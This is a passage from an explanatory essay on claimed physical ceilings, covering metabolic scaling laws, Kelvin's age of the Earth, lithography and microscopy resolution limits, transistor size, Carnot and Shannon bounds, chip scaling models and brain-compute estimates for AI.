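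In 2010 John DeLong and colleagues compared metabolic scaling across the major groups of organisms. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, they found that metabolic rate rises faster than mass in prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus), in proportion to mass in protists (larger single-celled organisms), and more slowly than mass in animals. James Brown, who developed the WBE model with two others, was a co-author. Clarke's figures fit this pattern, with an exponent of 1.28 for 165 kinds of prokaryotes and 1.00 for 103 kinds of protists.

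The exponent for prokaryotes is the least certain. Ilker and colleagues fitted a larger dataset and obtained an exponent of 1.11, but body mass accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in metabolic rate per gram. For protists and other single-celled organisms with a nucleus, they obtained 0.86, and mass accounted for 15 percent. In mammals and birds, it accounted for about 80 percent. The data therefore support an exponent of roughly 1 for microbes much better than any exact value above or below it.

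Microbes have no vessels, so the premise of a branching supply network fails for them. They take in food and release waste through their outer membranes. Biologists do not know why the data also fail to fit a rule like the surface law, with an exponent of 2/3, which this exchange through the membrane might suggest.

Simple animals without a circulatory system have exponents close to 1. Clarke gives 0.92 for sponges and for the group that includes jellyfish, and 0.97 for comb jellies, although each figure comes from only 3 to 13 species. Animals with a circulatory system mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Bivalve mollusks, for example, have an exponent of 0.76. Insects, which pipe air directly to their tissues, are slightly above this range at 0.82. This pattern is some of the best evidence that transport affects scaling. But decapods (crabs, shrimps and their relatives) and bristle worms, at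 0.69 and 0.61, fall below the lowest value that the WBE model allows.

The network theories also predict that a flat organism should have an exponent of 2/3. Clarke found few data to test this prediction, and they do not fit it. Colonies of bryozoans, tiny animals that can grow as a sheet over a rock, have exponents of about 1 when they are flat. An exponent of 1 would make sense if the members of a colony were independent, but in most bryozoans they specialize in tasks such as feeding or reproduction and pass supplies between them. Two species of flatworms have exponents of 0.72 and 0.75. Clarke suggests that flatworms are less flat than they look, but each of these exponents comes from comparisons within a single species, so they cannot settle the matter.

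One of these flatworms, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, shows how the 3/4 power can arise without blood vessels. It grows when it eats and shrinks when it starves, so biologists can measure the same species over a wide range of sizes. Ilker and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which the metabolic rate followed the 3/4 power closely. Each cell used about the same amount of energy in a large worm as in a small one. But cells in the largest worms held 8 times as much glycogen and 88 times as much fat as cells in the smallest, which made them heavier. The large worms used less energy per gram because more of each gram was stored fuel.

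Across all life, the 3/4 law fails by a wide margin. The species in the data that Ilker and colleagues used span 22 orders of magnitude in mass, yet 86 percent of them have a metabolic rate per gram within a factor of ten of the average, which is about 4 milliwatts. The smallest bacterium measured directly is in that range, and so is a resting orca. If one 3/4 line ran through all the species, the rate per gram would fall by a factor of 10^(22/4), or about 300,000, from the smallest to the largest. Within mammals or birds, larger species do use less energy per gram, but different groups have different baseline rates, and across all groups total metabolic rate scales with mass to a power closer to 1.

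### Growth and reproduction as the cause

Craig White and colleagues proposed in 2022 that scaling exponents result from the way natural selection shapes growth and reproduction, without any limit from geometry. Ilker and colleagues set out the model. A young animal puts its spare energy into growth. Once mature, it also spends energy on reproduction:

> before maturity: dM/dt = gM^b
>
> after maturity: dM/dt = gM^b − rM^c

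Here b is the scaling exponent of metabolism, g and r are constants, and c is larger than b. Reproduction therefore takes a larger share of the spare energy as the animal grows, and growth stops when the two terms are equal. An animal that stays small has little energy for offspring, but one that takes a long time to grow may die first. White and colleagues added up the energy spent on reproduction over a lifetime, weighted by the chance of surviving to each age, and looked for the exponent b that maximized the total.

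With plausible values for the other quantities, the best exponent was close to 3/4. When White and colleagues varied those values, the best exponent changed but was typically below 1. In this account, metabolic rate usually grows less than proportionally with size because selection favors that pattern, and physics doesn't prevent a species from having another exponent.

Critics have questioned whether the growth equations describe real animals such as chickens and fish. Ilker and colleagues add that the result depends on which ranges count as plausible, and that other ranges would not necessarily favor exponents below 1. Several of the model's inputs were taken from biology, and others, including the maximum lifespan, were guesses. The model therefore shows that selection could produce an exponent of about 3/4, but not that it did. The WBE model has much the same limitation, except that its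 assumptions are about blood vessels rather than life histories.

Independent evidence gives some reason to take growth seriously. Ilker and colleagues note that the maximum growth rate of a population's total mass follows roughly the 3/4 power of individual mass across the kingdoms of life. Metabolic rate does not follow that power over the same range, which is hard to reconcile with the view that metabolism sets the growth rate. *Linking scaling laws* (Hatton and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite view, held by several biologists, that basal metabolism adjusts to growth.

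Growth curves provide little evidence about the exponent. In 2001, West, Brown and Enquist used an exponent of 3/4 to rescale the growth of animals from guppies to cows, and the results all fell along one curve. When Ilker and colleagues used exponents of 0.55 and 0.95 instead, the results fell along a single curve about equally well.

### What the supply network limits

A limit on supply should matter most when demand is highest, yet most tests of the network theory used animals at rest. Hulbert reports that when nineteenth-century experimenters gave rabbits and dogs air with two to three times the normal amount of oxygen, their metabolic rates did not change, so the animals were evidently not short of oxygen. Clarke writes that cells draw on the blood according to the work they are doing, and that the body can raise or lower blood flow about tenfold to match. Demand therefore determines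 an individual animal's metabolic rate at any moment, which contradicts the WBE premise that delivery sets it.

During hard exercise, when the network is closest to its full capacity, the exponents that Hulbert collects range from 0.80 to 0.97. If 3/4 were a physical ceiling on how delivery can grow with size, these values should not occur. The faulty assumption is probably that blood flows through each capillary at the same speed and delivers the same amount of oxygen in every species. This may not be true of a running animal, because its heart beats faster and sends more of its blood to the muscles. In their 2005 reply, Brown and colleagues accepted that exponents for maximum rates are probably above 3/4, and left open whether their theory applied to those rates.

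Supply does constrain animals in other ways. Clarke argues that blood flow differs far more between small and large species than an individual can adjust it, so the build of the circulatory system must set the capacity. He also cites studies of amphipods, small relatives of shrimps. The largest species in a body of water are bigger where the water holds more oxygen, while the smallest are about the same size everywhere. Cold water holds more oxygen, so the effects of temperature and oxygen are easy to confuse. Data from Lake Titicaca, where the altitude reduces the oxygen, helped to separate them.

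The claims that survived are therefore less specific than those biologists set out to prove. In most groups of animals, metabolic rate rises more slowly than mass, and no test has found an exception to the rule that heat loss matches heat production and supply matches use. These balances do not determine an exponent, because animals of different sizes also differ in insulation, shape, stored fat, blood flow and way of life. Exponents near 2/3 or 3/4 remain useful summaries for particular groups and size ranges. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (2022) describes the slower rise of metabolic rate relative to mass as well characterized but "arguably, never explained". Ilker and colleagues think different groups may have different mechanisms.

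One bound covers all known organisms, but it is very loose. Cells power most of their work by breaking down a molecule called ATP. Ilker and colleagues calculated how much energy a gram of tissue would use if all the enzymes that break down ATP worked as fast as the fastest known motor protein, which comes from an alga. They got 33 watts per gram, more than 8,000 times the average in their data. Every species they plotted is below this bound, and discovering a faster protein would raise it.

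## Which other physical ceilings held and which did not

Metabolic scaling is a hard test case because animals differ in so many ways at once. Physicists and engineers have also derived ceilings for simpler things, such as lenses and telephone lines. Many of them published a number and the premises behind it, so when a ceiling was exceeded, we can identify which premise failed.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

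In the early 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth was between 24 million and 400 million years old. Many geologists of the time set no limit on its age. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) reconstructs the argument. Kelvin supposed that the Earth began as uniformly hot rock and has cooled from the surface inward ever since. The cooled layer thickens with time, so the older the planet, the more slowly temperature rises with depth. If T is the starting temperature relative to the surface, G the rise in temperature per meter of depth and κ a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock:

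> age = T² / (πκG²)

Kelvin estimated T at about 3,900°C from experiments on melting rock, and G at about 36°C per kilometer from measurements underground. With a typical κ for rock of 1.2 square millimeters per second, the formula gives about 100 million years. Kelvin also calculated how long the Sun could have shone using the energy released as its matter fell together, and got at most 100 million years. The agreement strengthened his confidence, and he later cut his estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years.

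The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but Kelvin's calculation gives only 24 to 96 million years, even with modern values. His mistake was to assume that the whole planet is rigid, so that heat can move through it only by conduction. John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, pointed this out in the journal *Nature* in 1895. If a solid lid 50 kilometers thick covers a fluid interior, convection keeps bringing heat up to the lid, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for much longer. Perry found that the measured gradients would then fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

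Kelvin had evidence that the Earth was rigid from studies of its tides, which showed that the mantle is as stiff as steel to a depth of at least 1,500 kilometers. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short times and still flow over a billion years. In a reply that appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin disputed that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, which he considered the main basis of Perry's case. That objection does not affect the argument that flowing rock could carry heat by convection.

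Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age hardly changes the answer. This heat arises throughout the 2,900 kilometers of the mantle, and in 100 million years conduction could bring up only the heat from the top 100 kilometers or so. Popular accounts nevertheless blame his error on radioactivity, which physicists recognized as a source of heat in 1903. His estimate of the Sun's age agreed with his estimate for the Earth but was wrong for an unrelated reason. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, an energy source unknown at the time.

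### The wavelength of light

A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than half the light's wavelength. Ernst Abbe formulated this diffraction limit in 1873, and both chipmakers and microscopists later derived ceilings from it.

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. The smallest feature they can print is:

> R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, k₁ is a constant that depends on the resist and the rest of the process, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced 15 years of predictions that this method, optical lithography, was about to reach its limit. In the late 1970s industry experts put the limit at about 1.4 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) and expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before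 the end of the 1980s. They assumed a shortest usable wavelength of 240 nanometers (billionths of a meter), a k₁ of 1 and an NA of at most about 0.167.

The aperture figure depended partly on what chipmakers wanted. A wider aperture keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, 0.5λ/NA², and chipmakers needed that depth to be about three times the feature size to leave a margin for error. With k₁ equal to 1, this requirement gives:

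> 0.5λ / NA² = 3λ / NA, so NA = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so this part of the "optical" limit had little to do with light. Chipmakers later learned to work with a ratio of one to one, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. The leading machines of the 1970s also used mirrors, which are hard to build with wide apertures. Manufacturers replaced these machines with ones that used lenses. Nikon and Canon then improved the lenses beyond what the experts had thought possible, and better resists and process control lowered k₁.

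| Case | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1 | 2.6 micrometers |
| Limit predicted at the time | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1 | 1.4 micrometers |
| With a wider aperture | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 micrometers |
| With the best k₁ in research by 1994 | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometers |
| Lowest k₁ with later optics | 193 nm | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.034 micrometers |

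By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometers and expected leading-edge chipmakers to stop using optical lithography within three or four years. But chipmakers kept using it, with 193-nanometer light, down to the 14-nanometer generation, as Markov recounts. One of their methods is to distort the pattern so that the blurred image comes out right.

The bottom row of the table comes closest to a real limit. According to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. This restricts how closely one exposure can pack lines together, but chipmakers can expose the same wafer several times and place new lines between the old ones. They also eventually moved to a much shorter wavelength, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), decades later than the forecasters of the 1970s had expected. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel is the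 first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with EUV machines of wider aperture. According to *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026), these machines cost $380 million each and print in one step some layers that ordinary EUV machines need several steps for.

In microscopy, Abbe's limit for visible light is 200 to 350 nanometers, which is too coarse to show a typical virus:

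> d = λ / (2n sin α)

Here n is the refractive index of the medium and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) explains how microscopists got past this limit. Patterned illumination improved resolution by at most a factor of two. To go much further with an ordinary lens, they had to keep the fluorescent molecules within one blurred spot from all glowing at once.

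Stefan Hell added a second laser beam, dark at its center, that switches off the molecules around the middle of the spot. The width of the part that still glows is:

> d = λ / (2n sin α × √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the beam's peak intensity and Iₛ is the intensity at which the switching saturates. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the microscope resolves details ten times finer than Abbe's limit. Eric Betzig proposed locating molecules a few at a time, while they are far enough apart for their blurs not to overlap. With N photons from one molecule, a microscopist can find the center of its blur to within about d/√N, so 100 photons also give a tenfold improvement. Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 prize with W. E. Moerner, who first detected single molecules in a solid.

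In *Ångström-resolution fluorescence microscopy*, Reinhardt, Masullo and colleagues (2023) distinguished two points about 0.85 nanometers apart by labeling neighboring molecules differently and imaging them in turn. In *Uninterrupted optical resolution of identical point scatterers undergoing nanometric changes in distance*, Hensel, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) resolved two molecules that glowed continuously, without imaging them in turn. They scanned a beam with a dark line in it across both molecules and calculated the distance between them from how faint their combined glow became. That distance changed between about 13 and 22 nanometers as the molecules moved. Abbe's formula still gives the size of a focused spot. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's account for general readers, says the formula "still holds but has been bypassed just the same".

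### The smallest transistor

Gordon Moore, known for Moore's law, asked the Caltech engineer Carver Mead whether quantum tunneling, in which electrons leak through thin insulators, would limit the size of transistors. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen found that two other effects would matter first. The insulating layer under the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor, breaks down in a strong electric field. When the channel that carries the current is too short, current can flow even while the transistor is off. They estimated that channels could shrink to a tenth of the shortest length then in use, and that a square centimeter could hold at most 10 to 100 million transistors.

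Mead gave the minimum transistor size as 150 nanometers in *Q&A*, an interview with Courtland. Chip dimensions fell below 100 nanometers by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, and transistor channels were about 10 nanometers long by 2020, according to *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020). Mead explained that his figure assumed no changes except smaller transistors and lower voltages. Engineers have since changed much more, including the transistor's shape. In many modern designs, the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, which gives it better control of the current without a thinner insulating layer.

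The estimate was still useful. It was about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible, Mead recalled, and it led people to take seriously the idea that the limit was far off. Hoeneisen and Mead set the limit too high, but they were right that transistors could get much smaller. Estimates can also err in the other direction. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* argues that a newer minimum of 1.2 nanometers, based on tunneling, is much too low. The voltage along the channel makes the barrier that blocks electrons shorter than the channel itself, so electrons leak through more easily than the 1.2-nanometer estimate allowed for.

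### Heat engines and the speed of light

A heat engine turns heat into work by letting it flow from a hot place to a cold one. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that its efficiency has a maximum that depends only on the two temperatures, which in modern notation is:

> maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs between steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C can convert at most 66 percent of the heat into work. Two centuries of engine builders have raised the hot temperature and reduced losses, but none has beaten the formula under the conditions it covers. Carnot's limit does not apply to a fuel cell, which produces electricity without first turning its fuel's energy into heat.

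Physicists have also looked for conditions that the formula leaves out. Aguilar and Lutz (2024), in *Correlated quantum machines beyond the standard second law*, analyzed microscopic engines whose states are correlated with those of their surroundings. Such an engine can exceed Carnot's limit because it draws work from the correlations as well as from heat. In their simulation, it stayed above the limit only for the first cycles. They describe the result as extending the second law of thermodynamics to cases where the standard version does not apply. Gabetti, Dolcini and Girolami (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Bound on Thermodynamic Efficiency and the Generalized Carnot's Theorem*, derived the exact maximum efficiency for engines that exchange heat with several sources, which can be lower than Carnot's limit.

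The speed of light is a practical constraint on chips as well as a law of nature. In one cycle of a 5-gigahertz clock, light travels six centimeters, not much more than the width of a large chip. Signals in wires are slower and cannot cross the whole chip in that time. Markov's survey highlights a bound that David Fisher derived in 1988 from the fact that signals have a finite speed. In t steps, a signal can reach at most about t^d processors in d dimensions, and each of them can do at most about t operations. If a task needs T operations in total, then:

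> t × t^d ≥ T, so t ≥ T^(1/(d+1))

Ignoring constant factors, a task of 10^12 operations takes at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a three-dimensional stack, however many processors are used. The minimum number of steps grows as the number of operations to the power 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. The extra 1 has a similar origin to the one in models of blood networks, which comes from the distance blood travels. Markov found the bound on computing steps reasonably tight, unlike most of the energy limits in his survey, because communication already slows many parallel programs.

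### Modems and Shannon's theorem

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a communication channel has a maximum rate for sending data with as few errors as one likes. For a channel with bandwidth B in hertz, signal power S and random noise of power N, the maximum in bits per second is:

> C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

In *Can X2 modems possibly work?*, Saltzer (1997) gave MIT students a puzzle about this theorem. A telephone line carried frequencies from about 300 to 2,400 hertz. With the loudest signal and the most noise that the telephone system's rules allowed, the formula gives a limit of about 25,000 bits per second. Yet modems were already running at 33,600, and a company had just announced one that received at 56,000.

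Modems could exceed 25,000 bits per second because many lines had less noise than the rules allowed, and a modem could measure the noise and adjust its speed. Linux Journal's *Internet Connections With the 56Kbps Modems* puts the theoretical maximum for an ordinary analog line at roughly 35,000 bits per second, so modems running at 33,600 had almost reached it.

The 56k modem used a different channel. Telephone exchanges converted each call into digital form, taking 8,000 samples a second with 7 usable bits each, or 56,000 bits per second. Rounding the samples added the noise that caused the limit of 35,000 bits per second. Internet providers, however, could send their data into the telephone network digitally. The exchange converted it to an analog signal only for the last stretch of wire to the customer, so it avoided the rounding. The exchange still had to sample customers' uploads, and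 their maximum stayed at 33,600.

Digital subscriber lines (DSL) removed another restriction, the narrow range of frequencies. The voice network imposed that range, and the copper wire could carry much higher frequencies. DSL equipment at the exchange connects directly to the customer's wire and bypasses the voice circuits. With a bandwidth of a million hertz, even a signal only three times as strong as the noise can carry 2 million bits per second. In 1997 telephone companies could already send 1.5 million bits per second, more than 40 times the supposed maximum, over a carefully chosen pair of wires less than 6,000 feet long. Shannon's theorem still held, and the old maximum still applied to connections through the voice network.

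### Four checks for a claimed ceiling

Kelvin's equation for heat flow, Abbe's formula and Shannon's theorem all survived, even though numbers that people had calculated from them did not. Four questions would have exposed most of the weak points:

1. Does the law limit the quantity claimed?
2. Which premises are design assumptions?
3. How far is present practice from the bound?
4. Is the claim a proof or an extended trend?

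Even a proven limit can apply to something other than the quantity of interest. Abbe's formula limits the width of a spot of light, but biologists wanted to know where molecules were. Markov's example from computer science is Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still answer that question about particular programs whenever they review each other's code.

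Design assumptions are easy to miss when they are hidden in a constant. Henderson found that lithography experts treated the performance of current equipment as an absolute limit, and that the constant k₁ summed up many poorly understood details of the manufacturing process. Constants measured on existing machines are therefore a good place to start looking for such assumptions. SpaceRef's *A map for the future* describes how the engineers James Meindl and Jeffrey Davis separated physical from design premises in microelectronics. Their fundamental limit depends only on temperature, and the less absolute limits they derived from it depend on assumptions about devices, circuits and systems.

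Whether a physical bound matters yet depends on how close current technology is to it. At 33,600 bits per second, modem designers had about 4 percent left to gain on an analog line, so any large improvement had to come from changing the channel. When technology is still several orders of magnitude from a bound, cost or engineering will probably stop progress first.

Trends need separate treatment because they can end without warning, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s, and because forecasters have extended them too far in both directions, as some did with computers' electricity use. Markov cites a "dark silicon" forecast that 99 percent of a chip would soon have to stay switched off at any moment to limit power consumption. The forecast extended trends in transistor size and power consumption, so it depended on how engineers would go on designing chips.

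Conservation of mass alone does not fix the exponent in metabolic scaling. Deriving the 3/4 figure also requires design assumptions about capillaries and branching. Exercising animals exceed the ceiling the law supposedly sets, and the law itself began as a rounded fit to data, decades before anyone derived it.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Four of these ceilings failed and three held, but those counts do not show how often physical ceilings fail, because broken limits attract more attention. Henderson studied optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and the microscopists won a Nobel Prize for getting past Abbe's limit. Historians have little reason to write about engineers working within Carnot's limit. The two groups also differ in kind, since the ceilings that held are general laws and most of those that failed were numbers for a particular object or technology.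 To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list the ceilings experts believed in at a given date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and then follow all of them.

Some false ceilings may also appear to have held. Henderson points out that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the change as the inevitable result of the wavelength of light. Companies that believe in a limit invest in alternatives. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If all chipmakers had given up on optical lithography around 1980, nobody would have found out that the 1.4-micrometer limit was wrong.

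## Applying biological energy scaling to chips and brains

Chips, like animals, depend on delivery networks, so some researchers have applied the biologists' equations to microprocessors. Others have used the brain, a kind of computer that runs on a fixed energy budget, to judge how much better computers can get.

### Wires in place of blood vessels

*Energy and time determine scaling in biological and computer designs* (Moses, Bezerra and colleagues, 2016) models a microprocessor as a network that delivers bits to transistors, much as blood vessels deliver oxygen to tissue. James Brown, who co-developed the WBE model, was a coauthor. On a chip, short, thin wires on the lowest layers connect nearby transistors, and longer, thicker wires on higher layers connect larger blocks. When n blocks join to form a larger one, the model's wires at the next level are n^(1/2) times as long, or 41 percent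 longer when n is 2. This is the WBE rule that a network must fill the body, applied to a flat chip's two dimensions instead of the body's three.

The WBE model minimizes energy alone, but Moses and colleagues minimize energy multiplied by time, which chip designers call the energy-delay product. By this measure, making a chip ten times as fast is as good as cutting its energy use to a tenth.

Chips also differ from animals in how centralized they are. All of a mammal's blood passes through the heart, but transistors can exchange bits with their neighbors directly. Rent's rule, a regularity that engineers found in circuit designs, describes how much communication stays local:

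> C = kn^p

Here C is the number of connections between a block of n components and the rest of the chip, k is the average number for a single component, and p is Rent's exponent. If p were 1, outside connections would grow in proportion to the number of components. If p is 1/2, a block with 100 times as many components has ten times as many outside connections, so most traffic stays inside the block. In the model, wire energy grows most slowly with the number of transistors when p is 1/2 or less. Moses and colleagues predict a value of 1/2 because lower values are harder to engineer and do not slow this growth further. Measured values approach 1/2.

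The other predictions follow from how chips shrank. Let N be the number of transistors on a chip whose area stays the same. The length of each transistor, and of the shortest wires, then falls as N^(−1/2). At constant voltage, the energy to switch a transistor or to charge a wire is proportional to its length. The delay in a wire depends on the ratio of its length to its width, which does not change if both shrink together. Transistors do get faster as they shrink, but they still have to wait for their bits to arrive. Therefore:

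> energy per step ∝ N × N^(−1/2) = N^(1/2)
>
> time per step ∝ (wire length / wire width)² = constant
>
> power ∝ N^(1/2), and operations per second ∝ N

Moses and colleagues compared these exponents with data on chips whose transistor counts span about six orders of magnitude:

| Quantity | Sample | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 523 microprocessors | 0.5 | 0.495 (0.46 to 0.53) |
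| Instructions per second | 100 Intel chips | 1 | 1.11 (1.07 to 1.15) |

If transistor switching speed had been the limit, the exponent for speed would have been 1.5. The measured exponent of 1.11 is much closer to 1, which supports the view that wires limit chips. Still, the difference between 1.11 and 1 amounts to a factor of between four and five over six orders of magnitude. Moses and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also raised clock speeds without changing the size of transistors, and that testers may have favored high-end chips.

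### Whether the model bounds chips

Moses and colleagues write that "engineered designs slightly outperform the theoretical optimum defined by the model". The model's optimum therefore cannot be a physical limit, and some chips evidently don't meet its assumptions.

The difference in what N means for mammals and chips limits the model more than the small misfit does. A mammal with more capillaries has a larger body, but the chips in the data gained transistors because each transistor became smaller, so the exponent of 1/2 reflects the history of miniaturization. Under the model's premises, a millionfold increase in N raised operations per joule a thousandfold. If transistors instead stay the same size and the chip grows, the factor N^(−1/2) drops out of the same equations. Power then grows at least in proportion to N, as does speed, and operations per joule stop improving.

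Several other premises are design assumptions. The model has a single flat layer of transistors and a perfectly scheduled flow of bits. It treats voltage as constant, although voltage fell about fivefold while transistor counts rose a millionfold. It leaves out leakage, the current that flows through idle transistors, which was taking a growing share of chips' power. The model predicts only the exponent, which is the slope of the line on a log-log plot. A better circuit design could lower every chip's power by the same factor without changing that exponent.

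A good fit to total power does not confirm the model's details either. In the model, the energy used by wires grows with the same exponent as the energy used by transistors. Yet George Bezerra, a member of the team, said in the abstract of a talk that energy for communication had grown faster than energy for computation, and that this pushed designers from single processors to multi-core chips, which contain several processors. Moses and Forrest likewise report in *Beyond Biology* (2012) that by the early 2000s wires used more power than the transistors they connected. The equations can explain part of the difference. When Rent's exponent is exactly 1/2, the energy used by wires has an extra factor of log N, which the exponent of 1/2 leaves out. This factor triples as N, the number of transistors, grows from a thousand to a billion.

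The biological evidence that one principle governs both chips and animals is also weak. Moses and colleagues' model for mammals makes each vessel's radius n^(−1/x) times its parent's, where x is 2 if branching preserves total cross-sectional area. They predict an x of about 2.18, which lets blood slow down before it reaches the capillaries. The resulting curve fits mammals' metabolic rates slightly better than an extended version of the WBE model does, but the best-fitting x is 2.50.

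Moses and colleagues expect scaling to change as chips gain more cores. They compare this to the evolution of multicellular animals, whose metabolic rate grows more slowly with mass than that of single-celled organisms. Once transistors stop shrinking, adding more of them takes more area, and signals between cores travel farther. A growing share of the power then goes to the network, unless designers find more efficient links, such as optical ones.

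Engineers, however, have options that evolution did not. The chip network most like blood vessels is the clock tree, which carries a timing signal to every part of the chip and can use up to 40 percent of its power. An early version followed the WBE branching rules almost exactly, in two dimensions. Its long, wide wires took so much power that engineers added repeaters, which amplify the signal along the way and allow thinner wires, whereas an artery cannot replenish its blood partway along. When other wiring outgrew the surface of the chip, manufacturers stacked more layers of metal on top, whereas blood's share of the body is about 8 percent in both mice and elephants. Designers can also arrange cores and programs so that most data travels a short distance, which Moses and Forrest compare to a city where nobody crosses town to buy milk. They conclude that whether the exponent shifts in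 multi-core chips depends on whether engineers keep finding ways around scaling constraints.

The model is therefore best read as a description of general-purpose processors from the decades when transistors were shrinking. Its speed data come from Dhrystone, an old test of ordinary instructions rather than the matrix arithmetic that AI chips perform. An AI chip can do more operations with the same number of transistors by using numbers with fewer bits, and no exponent in the model accounts for that.

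### Calories and neurons

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that the calories a primate can obtain determine how many neurons it can have, that human intelligence has reached an energy limit, and that computers are close to a similar one.

The premise about primates has support. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2012) started from the finding that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons. They compared this energy use with the energy a primate can get from raw food in the hours it has for feeding. They found a trade-off between a large body and a large number of neurons, which would explain why gorillas are heavier than humans but have much smaller brains. A person with an ape's diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. The researchers proposed that *Homo erectus* escaped the trade-off by cooking, which increases the energy people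 get from food.

Conservation of energy means that every brain needs enough fuel, but the number of neurons an animal can fuel depends on its diet and how long it spends feeding. If the cooking hypothesis is right, our ancestors got past a calorie limit by cooking their food. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that the human brain is 2 percent of body weight and uses 20 percent of the calories a person expends at rest. By Kleiber's formula, that is about 360 kilocalories a day, or 17 watts, for a 76-kilogram person. A second brain's worth of neurons would need about as much energy as there is in 100 grams of dry rice, which most people today could get.

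Infants have much less energy to spare. A newborn's brain uses 65 percent of the body's resting calories, so a brain twice as large would use more energy than the whole resting body does now. Energy and the width of the birth canal may well have limited the evolution of human brains. But this does not show that intelligence has reached an energy limit, even in humans.

Comparisons with other animals weaken the case that more neurons mean more intelligence. *Brain Efficiency* (2022), by Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics processors and deep learning, lists neuron counts for several species. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, while long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. Elephants have only about 6 billion there, but about 250 billion in the whole brain, compared with 80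 billion in humans. Neither count matches any obvious ranking of these species by intelligence, so an energy limit on the number of neurons is not automatically a limit on what an animal can do.

Birds show how much a brain's design matters. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A macaw's walnut-sized brain has more forebrain neurons than a macaque's lemon-sized one. Some parrots and crows solve problems about as well as apes do. Primate brains are therefore a poor guide to how many neurons can fit into a given mass, and so to what a brain of that size can do. These results do not contradict the calorie limit, because Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons but did not measure energy use.

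Adding neurons may also bring smaller and smaller gains. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that a "law of diminishing returns" is very likely, partly because larger brains need more energy. Brains could therefore stop evolving to be larger well before they reached a strict limit.

The comparison with computers also fails because an animal has to gather its own food to power its one brain, while a company can buy electricity for as large a machine as it can power and cool. A one-gigawatt data center draws as much power as 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. The comparison would hold only if computers were near a limit on operations per joule and the brain's efficiency indicated where that limit is.

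### Counting the brain's operations

In 2015, Dettmers estimated that a computer would need at least 10^21 FLOP/s to run the algorithms of a human brain, and concluded that runaway machine intelligence was unlikely this century. By 2021 he considered human-level AI physically impossible on classical computers. The physicist Steven Byrnes went through the estimate term by term that year. As Byrnes reads it, the calculation multiplies:

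> neurons × time steps per second × synapses per neuron × dendritic branches per neuron × 5 × 5

Synapses are the connections through which neurons receive signals, and dendritic branches are the thin extensions that carry those signals to the cell body. The two fives account for the last five time steps at each synapse and on each branch. The formula therefore requires a separate operation for every combination of a synapse, a branch and one recent time step for each.

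Byrnes objects that most of these combinations have no effect on one another. A synapse sits on one branch, and a program can compute its effect on a distant branch from a summary of what happened on the synapse's own branch. The program could process each synapse once and each branch once, so the numbers of synapses and branches should be added, not multiplied. It could also store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, which replaces the factor of 25 with something close to 1. In a typical time step, most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation by about another factor of ten.

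Together these changes lower the estimate about 50,000-fold, to roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this figure as his own estimate, because he was only arguing against Dettmers's number. Dettmers considered 10^21 too low, since neurons also process information through proteins and changes in gene activity. Byrnes answers that a machine needs the brain's algorithm but can leave out much of the biology that implements it.

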